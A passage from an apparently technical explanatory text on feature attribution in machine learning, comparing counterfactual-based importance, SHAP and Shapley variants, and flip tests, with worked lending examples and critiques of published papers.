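Counterfactual frequency importance gives a full point to every feature that a counterfactual changes. Albini and colleagues normalise the measure by dividing one point equally among those features:

$$\hat\Psi_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{\mathbf{1}\bigl[x^{(j)}_i \neq x_i\bigr]}{c_j},$$

where $k$ is the number of counterfactuals and $c_j$ is the number of features that counterfactual $j$ changes. Like the class-based Shapley values, these importances add up to 1.

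The two measures don't agree in general. In the six-feature version of the rule, the five changed features each have a normalised frequency of 1/5, but the Shapley values are 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12, 0 and 0.

Albini and colleagues prove that the measures are equal if every counterfactual is maximally sparse, meaning that restoring any one or more of its changed features restores the original class.

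To prove this, suppose a counterfactual changes $c$ features and satisfies the condition. We restore the applicant's values in a random order. Restoring a feature that the counterfactual did not change has no effect, so that feature's Shapley value is 0. The first changed feature we restore flips the class back, and later ones don't flip it again, because the condition also covers every larger group of restored features. Each changed feature comes first among the $c$ in $1/c$ of the orders, so its Shapley value is $1/c$, which is also its normalised frequency. Both measures are averages over the counterfactuals, so they remain equal when there are several.

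Even if restoring each feature alone would restore the class, the shares might not be equal, because in a model that can flip both ways, restoring a second feature might undo the effect of the first.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Under the rule "$x_1$ and $x_2$", changing both features from 1 to 0 is excessive because changing either one would flip the class, yet both measures give each feature 1/2. Albini and colleagues also state a weaker condition that holds exactly when the measures agree for a single counterfactual. They acknowledge that in practice it requires all the changed features to have equal Shapley values, so it offers little help in finding suitable counterfactuals.

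The theorem can justify treating a simple count as a set of Shapley values, provided that unnecessary changes have been removed. Once every change is necessary, the Shapley values depend only on which features each counterfactual changed, so calculating them adds no information to the count. All the differences between features come from the choice of counterfactuals.

A maximally sparse counterfactual doesn't always correspond to a minimal flipping set either. The refused applicant, for example, could get the loan with a pay rise of £15,000, or with a rise of £5,000 and a guarantor. In the second counterfactual both changes are necessary, so income and the guarantor get 1/2 each. But the two features are not a minimal flipping set, because a larger pay rise would be enough on its own. Maximal sparsity concerns only the particular values in the counterfactual. When every feature has two values,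 as in the four-feature rule, the two ideas coincide.

### Checking the published example

Albini and colleagues illustrate maximal sparsity with the same rule, but the sets they give are wrong. They say the counterfactual's changes can be reduced to $\{1,2\}$ or $\{1,3,4\}$. Suppose we change $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0 and then restore $x_2$. The applicant still has a default, so the bank still refuses her. The change to $x_2$ was therefore unnecessary, and $\{1,2\}$ fails their definition. The set $\{1,3,4\}$ fails for the same reason.

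The sets that satisfy the definition are $\{1\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{2,4\}$. If she loses her home and her job, for example, restoring either one gets her the loan again. The published sets are the minimal sufficient sets. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem. It also doesn't seem to have affected the experiments, because the search procedure keeps restoring features as long as the class stays flipped, and in this example that leads to the correct sets.

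The result also depends strongly on the reduction. If we keep only the change to $x_1$, it gets all the credit. If we keep the changes to $x_2$ and $x_3$, they get half each and $x_1$ gets nothing. Averaging over all three correct sets gives 1/3 each to $x_1$ and $x_2$, and 1/6 each to $x_3$ and $x_4$, whereas before the reduction $x_1$ had more than twice the Shapley value of $x_2$. Albini and colleagues also found that, on real data, removing unnecessary changes altered the rankings much more than normalising the counts did.

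The paper's proof contains another slip. It treats the features as voters who must all be present to win, which is correct when moving from the applicant to the counterfactual, because every change is needed to flip the class. But the paper's value function starts at the counterfactual, where restoring any one changed feature is enough to flip it back. Reversing the direction doesn't change the size of the Shapley values, so the theorem still holds.

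Their extension to other power indices needs a larger correction. They state that the equality also holds for any index that divides the credit equally among the necessary changes, and they count the Banzhaf value among these indices. With $c$ necessary changes, restoring a feature flips the class only if none of the other $c-1$ changed features has been restored. This happens in one of the $2^{c-1}$ combinations of those features, so the Banzhaf value is $1/2^{c-1}$. It equals $1/c$ for one or two changes, but for three it is 1/4 instead of 1/3.

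Dividing the Banzhaf values by their total solves the problem, but only if we do this for each counterfactual before averaging. Suppose one counterfactual changes only $x_1$ and another changes only $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$. The normalised frequency of $x_1$ is 1/2. If we average the raw Banzhaf values first and normalise afterwards, $x_1$ gets 4/7, because the second counterfactual's Banzhaf values have a smaller sum than the first's.

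### Dividing the change in score

Equal shares don't much help someone who has a single counterfactual and wants to know which of its changes matters most. One solution is to use the score instead of the class flip. In *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, Meulemeester, Mazzine Barbosa De Oliveira and Martens (2023) developed CounterShapley, which calculates Shapley values for the changes in a counterfactual. It starts with the applicant, makes the changes in every possible order and averages each change's effect on the score. The values add up to the counterfactual's score minus the applicant's.

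In an example of CounterShapley, a model rejects a credit card application from a 20-year-old with a salary of $1,200. It would have approved the application if the applicant were 28 and had a salary of $4,000. These changes raise the score from 0.2 to 0.95, above the threshold of 0.5. CounterShapley attributes 53.3% of the rise (about 0.40) to salary and 46.7% (about 0.35) to age.

Meulemeester and colleagues assume that no smaller set of the changes would flip the class. By the 2023 theorem, class-based Shapley values would therefore give age and salary half each. Their CounterShapley values differ by 0.05 because the salary change alone would raise the score by 0.05 more than the age change alone. Neither change alone would flip the class, so this is a difference between two scores below the threshold.

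CounterShapley is equivalent, apart from the signs, to CF-SHAP with one counterfactual, although it was presented as quite different from SHAP. SHAP can also take a single input as its baseline. If that input is the counterfactual, SHAP follows the same paths backwards, so it gives the same values with opposite signs. CounterShapley's main practical benefit is speed. With $c$ changed features, it needs the model's score for $2^c$ mixed inputs, which is only 8 when $c$ is 3, however many features the model has.

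Meulemeester and colleagues also offer a faster, greedy method. It first makes the change that raises the score most, then whichever remaining change raises it most, and so on. The result depends on this one order, so a change that is powerful only in combination with another can get too much or too little credit. If the effects of the changes add up, the greedy method and CounterShapley give the same values.

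Lu and Borgonovo (2025), in *Combining Counterfactuals and Sensitivity Analysis*, similarly argue for dividing the change in the prediction into the effects of individual features and of their interactions, because a count of changes shows neither the size nor the direction of a feature's effect. They warn that some of the mixed inputs used in this division may be impossible, such as a 30-year-old with 25 years in the same job, and their algorithm identifies these inputs. Impossible inputs can also affect CounterShapley and class-based Shapley values.

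### Aumann-SHAP

An interaction is the part of the score change that appears only when two or more features change together. Shapley values split it equally among those features. Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, object that the equal split ignores what happens between the starting point and the counterfactual. They divide each feature's change into $m$ small steps, calculate a Shapley value for every step of the interaction, and add up the values of the steps that belong to each feature.

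Their main example is the score $x_1x_2^2 + x_3$, with all three features going from 0 to 1. Changing $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone has no effect, but changing both adds 1, so this whole amount is an interaction. Ordinary Shapley values give each of them 1/2. With $m$ steps, the share of $x_1$ is

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{6m}.$$

When $x_1$ takes a step of size $1/m$, the score rises by $x_2^2/m$, and $x_2$ is equally likely to have taken any number of its steps from 0 to $m$. The share of $x_1$ is therefore the average of $x_2^2$ over these positions. It is 1/2 with one step and 5/12 with two, and it approaches 1/3 as the steps get smaller, so the share of $x_2$ approaches 2/3.

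In the limit, the two features move together along a straight line from 0 to 1, and each gets credit for its own effect on the score at every point. Economists call this the Aumann–Shapley value, and Integrated Gradients, a well-known attribution method, uses the same idea. Belahcen and Mussard prove that their method reaches this limit if the score is smooth. The proof doesn't cover the class itself or tree models, whose scores jump. For tree models, Belahcen and Mussard increase the number of steps until the shares stop changing noticeably.

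They call 1/3 and 2/3 the correct division and describe the equal split as biased. But their answer depends on how we record the features. Recording $u = x_2^2$ instead of $x_2$ leaves the starting point, the counterfactual and the model unchanged, but the interaction becomes $x_1u$, and Aumann-SHAP gives each feature 1/2. Ordinary Shapley values don't have this problem, because they use only each feature's starting and counterfactual values. The straight line is a reasonable convention, but the model doesn't determine it, and a real applicant is unlikely to follow it.

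Categorical features may have no intermediate values, in which case Belahcen and Mussard use a weighted average of the scores at the two ends. If every changed feature is of this kind and has the same number of steps, the interaction grows in the same way for each, so the method goes back to equal shares. Applied this way to the four-feature rule, it would give the ordinary Shapley values.

They compared the two divisions on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants. For one applicant, a counterfactual changed four features and raised the score by 0.657.

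| Changed feature | Equal split | Aumann-SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Checking account | 0.333 | 0.439 |
| Credit history | 0.177 | 0.093 |
| Loans elsewhere | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Housing | 0.017 | 0.012 |

The checking account comes first with either method, but credit history falls from second place to third. The two methods gave different feature orders for 17 of 138 low-scoring applicants with successful counterfactuals, or 12.3%.

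In a heart disease example, cholesterol's share of a three-way interaction was +0.0034 under equal splitting and −0.0044 under Aumann-SHAP. Belahcen and Mussard warn that the wrong sign could misdirect treatment. However, the whole interaction was only 0.0103, and these shares leave out cholesterol's separate effect and its pairwise interactions. They don't show that cholesterol's total contribution had the wrong sign, or that either method describes how cholesterol affects the disease.

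Belahcen and Mussard also tested whether the rankings led to quick flips. They took an image of a 1 and a counterfactual image of a 7, and replaced the pixels of the 1 with those of the 7 in the order each method ranked them. The probability of a 7 reached 50% after 4 pixels with Aumann-SHAP and 5 with equal splitting. When they started with the pixels that differed most between the images, it took 14. On this pair of images, using either Shapley method instead of the size of each pixel's change made much more difference than the choice between the two Shapley methods.

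## Why do Shapley scores and flip tests rank features differently?

A linear score has no interactions for Shapley values to split between features. Even so, SHAP and flip distance can rank its features in opposite orders. Suppose the score is

$$f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 + b,$$

where $b$ is a constant. An input scores 0.3 above the threshold. The baseline is a single input whose values are lower, by 0.1 for $x_1$ and by 1.0 for $x_2$.

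In a linear score, each feature adds the same amount whichever features came before it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the resulting formula for SHAP when the replacement values ignore correlations:

$$\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \mu_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ is its average in the baseline. The SHAP values are therefore 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 for $x_1$ and 1 × 1.0 = 1.0 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ leads. The flip distances are 0.3/2 = 0.15 and 0.3/1 = 0.3, so $x_1$ leads.

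Another flip test sets one feature at a time to its baseline value. Doing this to $x_1$ lowers the score by 0.2, leaving it 0.1 above the threshold. Doing it to $x_2$ lowers the score by 1.0 and flips the class. This test gives the same ranking as SHAP and a different one from flip distance.

| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, applied to the score | 0.2 | 1.0 | $x_2$ |
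| SHAP, applied to the class | 0 | 1 | $x_2$ |
| Does the baseline value flip the class? | no | yes | $x_2$ |
| Does lowering the feature by 0.2 flip the class? | yes | no | $x_1$ |
| Flip distance | 0.15 | 0.3 | $x_1$ |

The first three measures move each feature to its baseline value, which is ten times as far away for $x_2$ as for $x_1$. The last two compare the features over equal distances. In this example, the measures disagree because of the size of the changes, not because some use the score and others use the class.

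In general, SHAP ranks the features of a linear score by $|w_i(x_i-\mu_i)|$ and flip distance ranks them by $|w_i|$. If $d_i$ is the flip distance of feature $i$, the two are related by

$$|\phi_i| = |f(x)-t| \times \frac{|x_i-\mu_i|}{d_i}.$$

The fraction is the number of flip distances between the input and the baseline, 0.67 for $x_1$ and 3.33 for $x_2$. If the fraction is above 1 and the baseline lies in the direction of the flip, setting the feature to its baseline value flips the class. SHAP therefore gives the ranking that flip distance would give if each feature were measured in units of its own deviation from the baseline. The two rankings agree when all the deviations are equal. In the example they disagree because $x_2$ deviates more than twice as far as $x_1$, which more than makes up for its smaller weight.

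### Small changes and large changes

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) makes the same distinction with a model of someone's capital in ten years, $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. Suppose she has put £100,000 into the first and £1,000 into the second. Multiplying each weight by the amount invested shows that the first will provide £105,000 of her capital and the second only £10,000. The weights alone show where to put the next pound, since it would add £10 in the second investment and only £1.05 in the first.

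Features with unusual values rank higher under large changes, while features with large weights rank higher under small, equal changes. Shapley values can be computed with either kind of change. *VARSHAP* (2025) changes the features slightly around the input and uses Shapley values to divide the resulting output variance among them. For a linear score, the size of a feature's attribution is $w_i^2$ times the variance of the changes made to it. If that variance is the same for every feature, the features rank in the same order as they do by flip distance.

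### Score or class

Applying SHAP to the class instead of the score can make features tie but can't reverse their order if the score is linear, the baseline is a single input, and all the contributions have the same sign. This is because whenever adding a feature with a smaller contribution would flip the class, adding one with a larger contribution instead would flip it too.

The order can reverse when there are several baseline inputs. Suppose an approved applicant scores 0.3 above the threshold and the baseline contains four people. Her income adds 0.2 to her score compared with each of them. Her savings add 0.4 compared with one of them and nothing compared with the other three. SHAP gives income 0.2 and savings 0.1 when it divides up the score, but gives income 0 and savings 1/4 when it divides up the class, because only the difference in savings is ever large enough to change the class.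 Dividing up the class therefore favours features with rare but decisive effects over features with steady, smaller ones.

### The choice of baseline

Changing the baseline can alter the SHAP ranking but not the flip-distance ranking, because flip distance doesn't use a baseline. If the input in the linear example had exceeded the baseline by 1.0 in $x_1$ and 0.1 in $x_2$, the SHAP values would have been 2.0 and 0.1. A feature whose value equals its baseline gets a SHAP value of zero, however large its weight. For a linear score, the SHAP ranking stays the same if the new baseline multiplies every feature's deviation by the same factor.

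Sarpong and Commey show the effect of the baseline with the score $x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets an attribution of 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1. Both attributions are correct because each divides up the change in score from a different baseline.

CF-SHAP's use of counterfactuals is one such change of baseline. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) also compares refused applicants with people who passed, and considers two ways to choose the comparison group. One draws people at random from those who passed within a band of scores. The other picks the people who most often share a final group with the applicant in the model's decision trees. The feature with the largest contribution becomes the leading candidate for the stated reason for refusal, so that reason can depend on how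 the lender chose the comparison group.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, measured how much such choices matter. They describe 26 methods by how each removes features, which output it explains and how it summarises the effects. They then combined different removal and summary rules into 30 methods and explained 256 predictions from census data. Methods that replaced features with fixed default values, or with values drawn evenly from each feature's range, gave very different results from the rest. Shapley values were fairly close to Banzhaf values and to the results of removing one feature at a time. On this dataset, the replacement values seem to have mattered more than whether the method considered every combination of features.

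### One feature or all combinations

For a linear score, testing one feature at a time gives the same result as averaging over all combinations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) points out that a feature's SHAP value in a linear model doesn't depend on the values of the other features. In a tree model it can depend on them, so two models that predict equally well may have different attributions.

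When features can replace one another, testing them one at a time understates their importance. Suppose an applicant's score rises by 1 if she has a home, a guarantor or both, and by 0.3 if she has a steady job. She has all three, and the baseline has none. Removing only the home or only the guarantor changes nothing, while removing the job lowers the score by 0.3, so testing one feature at a time ranks the job first. Shapley values rank it last, at 0.3, with the home and the guarantor at 1/2 each.

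The opposite happens when features affect the score only in combination. For the score $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), removing either feature lowers the score by 1, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each. A third feature that adds 0.7 by itself would rank last in the one-at-a-time test and first by Shapley value.

A threshold can create interactions between features even when the score is linear. Suppose a score is 0.3 above the threshold and two features each contribute 0.2 to it. Removing either feature alone doesn't flip the class, but removing both does.

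### Correlated features

If the features are independent, it makes no difference whether SHAP's replacement values respect correlations. Chen and colleagues use the score $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the point (1, 1, 1), with features that each average 0. With independent features, the SHAP values are 1, 2 and 3. If the features are normally distributed with equal variances, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.8, respecting the correlation changes the values to 1, 2.4 and 2.6. Correlated features share credit because each gives information about the other.

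SHAP values that account for correlations between features can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Suppose the score is $2x_1 + 0.5x_3$, and an unused feature $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. At (1, 1, 1), these SHAP values are 1.1, 0.9 and 0.5. The unused feature ranks second, although changing it alone could never flip the class. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a linear model that predicts deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index got some of the credit, although the model didn't use it. A flip test could also give body mass index credit if it changed waist size whenever it changed body mass index.

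Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the data. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of SHAP value. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, in order of rank. Following the ranking that ignored correlations lowered the predicted risk of default much more. In a second experiment, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and the ranking that respected correlations found more of the 40.

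The loan experiment supports ignoring correlations when an applicant wants to change the model's prediction. It doesn't show that she should follow SHAP instead of flip distance, because the experiment moved features to their averages, which is the change SHAP measures. If it had moved every feature by the same small amount in the helpful direction, ranking features by weight would have lowered the risk fastest.

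These choices can also affect one another. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Covert and colleagues used a second network to estimate the classifier's output when some pixels were removed. Removing any single pixel had almost no effect, probably because its value could be predicted from neighbouring pixels. Shapley values for the same classifier still highlighted the parts that distinguished the digit from others.

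### Same order, different proportions

Two methods can put features in the same order and still disagree about how much they matter. Mothilal and colleagues use a model that predicts class 1 if

$$0.45x_1 + 0.1x_2 \geq 0.5,$$

where both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They explain its prediction at (1, 1).

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, training data as baseline | 0.69 | 0.28 |
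| SHAP, median input as baseline | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| DiCE counterfactuals | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Mothilal and colleagues' conference poster reverses the last two rows. Every method ranks $x_1$ first, and so does flip distance, which is 0.11 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. The rule for linear scores predicts the same order, because both features are 0.5 above their averages and only the weights differ. But the gap between the features varies by method. LIME's score for $x_1$ is nearly five times its score for $x_2$, SHAP's is about two and a half times with the training data as baseline, and the counterfactual scores are almost equal.

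The ratio between the two SHAP values is smaller than the ratio between the weights because Mothilal and colleagues applied SHAP to the predicted class rather than the score. For random inputs, the model predicts class 1 one time in 36. With $x_1$ fixed at 1, it predicts class 1 half the time, and with $x_2$ fixed at 1, one time in nine. Shapley's formula then gives 0.68 for $x_1$ and 0.29 for $x_2$, close to the published figures. Applied to the score, SHAP would give 0.225 and 0.05, which have the same ratio as the weights.

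The median baseline gives $x_1$ all the credit because the median of $x_2$ happens to be just high enough. With $x_1$ at 1 and $x_2$ at its median of 0.5, the score is exactly 0.5, the threshold for class 1. If the median of $x_2$ had been 0.49, reaching the threshold would have required both features, and each would have got 1/2.

The counterfactual scores measure how often a generator changes each feature, and both generators changed both features nearly every time. The scores count changes of any size, which is mostly why Mothilal and colleagues conclude that counterfactual methods give the two features almost equal importance. Replacing $x_1$ with a random value flips the class 89% of the time, compared with 50% for $x_2$, so a direct measure of flips clearly separates the two features.

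### When is a disagreement informative?

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two attribution methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. The path is the route from the baseline to the input, and the perturbation distribution is the set of changes a method tries. If these differ, they say, the disagreement reflects the choices and not the model. They propose four steps for investigating one:

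1. Check that both methods explain the same output and define the features in the same way.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by running it again with more computation.
4. Report a real disagreement only if none of these accounts for the difference.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) follows the first step by making every method explain the same output of a given model, which is the log odds for its linear model. Otherwise, methods might differ only because some explain log odds and others explain probabilities.

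The third step matters for methods that rely on random samples. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) studies what happens to SHAP and LIME when ages are grouped into bins. Changes in SHAP's attribution to age correlated with changes in the predicted probability at 0.42 to 0.76, compared with about 0.10 for LIME. The definitions might explain this. Because of completeness, a change in the output has to show up in some feature's SHAP value, while LIME's linear fit can absorb it in the constant term. But LIME's results for the same input varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's, so noise could be hiding a similar correlation for LIME. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

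Sarpong and Commey's survey largely leaves out counterfactual explanations, but its steps are still useful for comparing SHAP with flip tests. In the linear example, SHAP and flip distance fail the first step because SHAP divides up the score, while flip distance concerns the class. Applying SHAP to the class removes that difference, but SHAP still ranks $x_2$ first. The second step shows that the rankings differ because flip distance has no baseline, so there is no reason to think either method is wrong.

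But their principle is too broad, because whether different choices lead to different answers can depend on the model. In one of their own examples, the score $1 - e^{-5x}$ rises steeply from a baseline of 0 and has almost levelled off at $x = 1$. SHAP gives the feature 0.993, while multiplying the gradient at $x = 1$ by the distance from the baseline gives only 0.034. The two numbers would be equal for a linear score, so the gap shows that the score is curved, even though under their principle a disagreement between methods that differ in this way would be uninformative.

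Another approach is to check each method against its own correct answer instead of against other methods. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a neural network to forecast a simple chaotic system whose equations they knew. They used the equations to calculate separate reference answers for the effects of small changes and for contributions relative to a baseline. The network's explanations could differ most from these answers where its forecasts were best, so accurate forecasts didn't guarantee that the network had learned the right relationships. Lenders don't know the true equations for repayment, but they can still check a claim about flips by changing the feature and running the model again.

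## Can a feature that decides the class get a Shapley score of zero?

SHAP can give a score of exactly zero to a feature that decides the class, and a sizeable score to one that can't change it. Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and Olivier Létoffé have published examples of this since 2023. They compare each feature's SHAP score with its relevance, that is, whether it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. They calculate the scores exactly on small models, so the discrepancies don't come from the approximations in the SHAP software.

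### A score with two features

The simplest example, from Létoffé and colleagues, has two features with two values each. We can read $x_1 = 1$ as a new customer and $x_2 = 1$ as a good repayment record. The bank gives all new customers the same score and uses the record only for existing customers.

| | Good record ($x_2 = 1$) | Bad record ($x_2 = 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| New customer ($x_1 = 1$) | 1 | 1 |
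| Existing customer ($x_1 = 0$) | 3/2 | −1/2 |

The applicant is a new customer with a good record, so she scores 1. If the bank approves scores above 1.2, it refuses her. It would refuse her as a new customer whatever her record, but an existing customer with the same record would get the loan. So being new decides the class by itself, and her record is irrelevant.

If all four combinations are equally likely, the average scores with different features fixed are

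$$v(\emptyset) = \tfrac34, \qquad v(\{1\}) = 1, \qquad v(\{2\}) = \tfrac54, \qquad v(\{1,2\}) = 1.$$

With two features, each step has a weight of 1/2.

| Feature | Added first | Added second | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ (new customer) | ½ × (1 − 3/4) = +1/8 | ½ × (1 − 5/4) = −1/8 | 0 |
| $x_2$ (good record) | ½ × (5/4 − 3/4) = +1/4 | ½ × (1 − 1) = 0 | 1/4 |

Being new raises the average score when we don't know her record, because half of the existing customers have bad records and very low scores. Once we know her record is good, being new lowers the score. The two effects cancel, so being new gets a Shapley score of zero, much as flips in opposite directions can cancel in a class-based Shapley sum. Her record gets all the credit because it raises the average before we know she is new.

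The exact zero depends on the numbers much more than the wrong ranking does. If new customers score $c$ instead of 1, the SHAP score of $x_1$ is $(c-1)/2$, which is zero only when $c = 1$. The score of $x_2$ stays at 1/4, so $x_2$ ranks first for any $c$ between 0.5 and 1.5. Up to $c = 1.2$, the bank still refuses the applicant, and being new is still the only thing that keeps her from the loan, so the ranking is wrong for any $c$ between 0.5 and 1.2.

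The scores also depend on the baseline. If 80% of customers had good records instead of half, then for the same model and applicant, $x_1$ would get −0.15 and $x_2$ would get 0.10, which is the right order.

### Numbered classes

Létoffé and colleagues give another example, a decision tree with three features and four classes, numbered 0, 1, 4 and 7. The first two features have two values each and the third has three. The tree predicts class 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it predicts class 0 for four of the six combinations of the other features, and classes 4 and 7 for the remaining two.

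For the input (1, 1, 2), the prediction is class 1. Only a change to $x_1$ can alter it, and any such change does. Yet SHAP gives $x_1$ a score of 0, $x_2$ a score of 0.083 and $x_3$ a score of −0.5. The score for $x_3$ is the largest in magnitude because $x_3 = 2$ rules out classes 4 and 7, which lowers the average class number.

One could object that this average is meaningless if the class numbers are only names. Renumbering classes 4 and 7 as 2 and 3 doesn't alter the tree, but it changes the scores to 0.28, 0.03 and −0.22, so $x_1$ now ranks first. If we instead code the predicted class as 1 and all others as 0, $x_1$ gets 1/2 and the other features get 0.

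Using 1 and 0 in this way also rules out a zero for any feature that guarantees the class by itself. Adding such a feature to a set either raises the average to 1 or leaves it there, and it must raise the average when the feature comes first, as long as the baseline contains some inputs from other classes. In the lending example, dividing up the class instead of the model's score gives $x_1$ a Shapley score of size 3/8 and $x_2$ one of size 1/8. The objection is therefore a good reply to the decision tree but only a partial reply to the lending example, because the irrelevant feature still gets some credit there.

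### Models with two classes

The problem also occurs when there are only two classes. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, studied models in which the class and every feature are either 0 or 1. They proved that for any odd number of features, three or more, there is a model and an input for which a relevant feature gets a SHAP score of zero. For any number of features, four or more, an irrelevant feature can get the largest score.

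The zero comes from taking any rule, copying it onto a separate set of features, and adding a switch that chooses between the original and the copy. In the smallest case, a bank consults one of two credit agencies. Let $x_1$ be 1 if agency A gives a good report, $x_2$ be 1 if agency B does, and $x_3$ be 1 if the bank consults B and 0 if it consults A. When an applicant has good reports from both agencies and the bank consults B, the SHAP scores of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1/8, 3/8 and 0.

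If we know only that A's report is good, learning that the bank consults B lowers the chance of approval from 3/4 to 1/2. If we know only that B's report is good, learning the same thing raises the chance from 3/4 to 1. These effects cancel, so the choice of agency gets a score of zero. This seems reasonable here, because switching agencies alone would not change the decision. The choice of agency is relevant only because the applicant would be refused if the bank switched to A and A's report also turned bad.

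A relevant feature may be unable to flip the class alone, so this example doesn't settle whether a feature that can flip it might get a score of zero. A four-feature rule shows that it can. Suppose a model predicts class 1 if $x_1 = 1$ and the other three features all have the same value, or if $x_1 = 0$ and they don't. Changing $x_1$ flips the class for every input. The table shows what happens at the input (1, 1, 1, 1), with all 16 inputs equally likely.

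| Features fixed before $x_1$ | Average class before | Average class after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| one | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| three | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 |

Each row has a weight of 1/4, so the SHAP score of $x_1$ is zero. The other features get 1/6 each. No bank would use such a rule, but it shows that a feature with a SHAP score of zero can still have a flip frequency of 100%.

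Huang and Marques-Silva give an example in which an irrelevant feature ranks first. Their model predicts class 1 only if $x_4 = 1$ and exactly one of the other three features is 0. At (1, 1, 1, 1) the prediction is class 0. Changing any one of the first three features flips it, but changing $x_4$ can't help flip it, because $x_4 = 0$ guarantees class 0. The Shapley scores are −0.12 for each of the first three features and +0.17 for $x_4$. The score for $x_4$ is positive because having $x_4 = 1$ doubles the average chance of class 1, from 3/16 to 3/8.

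Irrelevant features with nonzero scores are much easier to find. Under the original lending rule, a lender could easily meet an applicant who owns a home and has no default, job or guarantor. Her home makes the job and the guarantor irrelevant. SHAP, applied to the class with all 16 inputs equally likely, still gives each of them about −0.03, because lacking either one lowers the chance of approval for someone who might not own a home.

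The theorems don't show how often the more serious failures occur. Huang and Marques-Silva also calculated lower bounds on the number of affected models, which they call fairly loose. With five features, at least 14 of about 4.3 billion possible models give some relevant feature a score of zero, though the true number may be far higher.

In another paper, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) extended the argument to features with more than two values and models with more than two classes. They also proved that an adversarial example with no unnecessary changes leaves every irrelevant feature unchanged. An attacker trying to change as few features as possible could therefore waste effort on those SHAP ranks highest.

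### Continuous scores

All of these models jump from one output to another, and someone might blame the jumps. Létoffé and colleagues therefore built a score that is Lipschitz-continuous, which means that it can't change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Both features range evenly from 0 to 2. For one choice of their parameter, we can write the score as $f(x) = x_1 + g(x)$, where

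$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x_1 \le 1,\ x_2 \le 1\\ 2(x_1-1) & \text{if } x_1 \ge 1,\ x_2 \le 1\\ 14(x_1-1)(x_2-1) & \text{if } x_1 \le 1,\ x_2 \ge 1\\ 2(x_1-1)(2-x_2) & \text{if } x_1 \ge 1,\ x_2 \ge 1.\end{cases}$$

Every line of $g$ is zero when $x_1 = 1$, so at the input (1, 1) the score is 1 and changing $x_2$ alone can't affect the score or the class. Even a slight change to $x_1$ affects the score, and if the threshold is 0.95, lowering $x_1$ by 0.05 flips the class.

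The average score is 1/2 with nothing fixed, 1 with $x_1$ fixed and 3/2 with $x_2$ fixed. The SHAP score of $x_1$ is therefore the average of +1/2 and −1/2, which is zero, and the SHAP score of $x_2$ is 1/2. The cause is again a region far from the input, where $x_1$ is low and $x_2$ is high. The score there falls as low as −14, which lowers the overall average.

This example answers the objections about jumps and class labels, because its output is an ordinary number that varies continuously. It is still contrived, since the coefficient of 14 was chosen to make the averages come out right and lenders' scores don't normally behave like this. The example proves that the failure can occur in a continuous model, but not that it is common among such models.

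### What SHAP was meant to measure

Perhaps the best defence of SHAP is that it divides up the difference between the applicant's score and the average, which it does correctly in every example above, and was never a measure of relevance. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that the original proposal included a stronger claim, and they quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero.

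The answer depends on what counts as influence. Under Štrumbelj and Kononenko's condition, a feature has no influence if adding it never changes the average, whichever other features are fixed. The repayment record doesn't meet this condition, because it changes the average when we don't know whether the applicant is new. The promise therefore holds for SHAP in its technical sense, but not in the sense an applicant would probably assume, which is that changing the feature can't affect her decision. Also, while the condition guarantees a zero for features that never have an effect, it doesn't guarantee that a feature with a zero has no effect.

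Létoffé and colleagues quote another defence, from Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik (2025), who acknowledge that studies have found limitations but point to SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness" and to discoveries made with its help and published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity doesn't establish rigour, and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. Popularity is certainly weak evidence, but the counterexamples give little reason to doubt the answer a researcher got by using SHAP to find out what distinguishes a patient from the average one, because that is close to what SHAP measures. The counterexamples are a problem for anyone who took a low score to mean that changing the feature would make no difference, or a high score to mean that it would.

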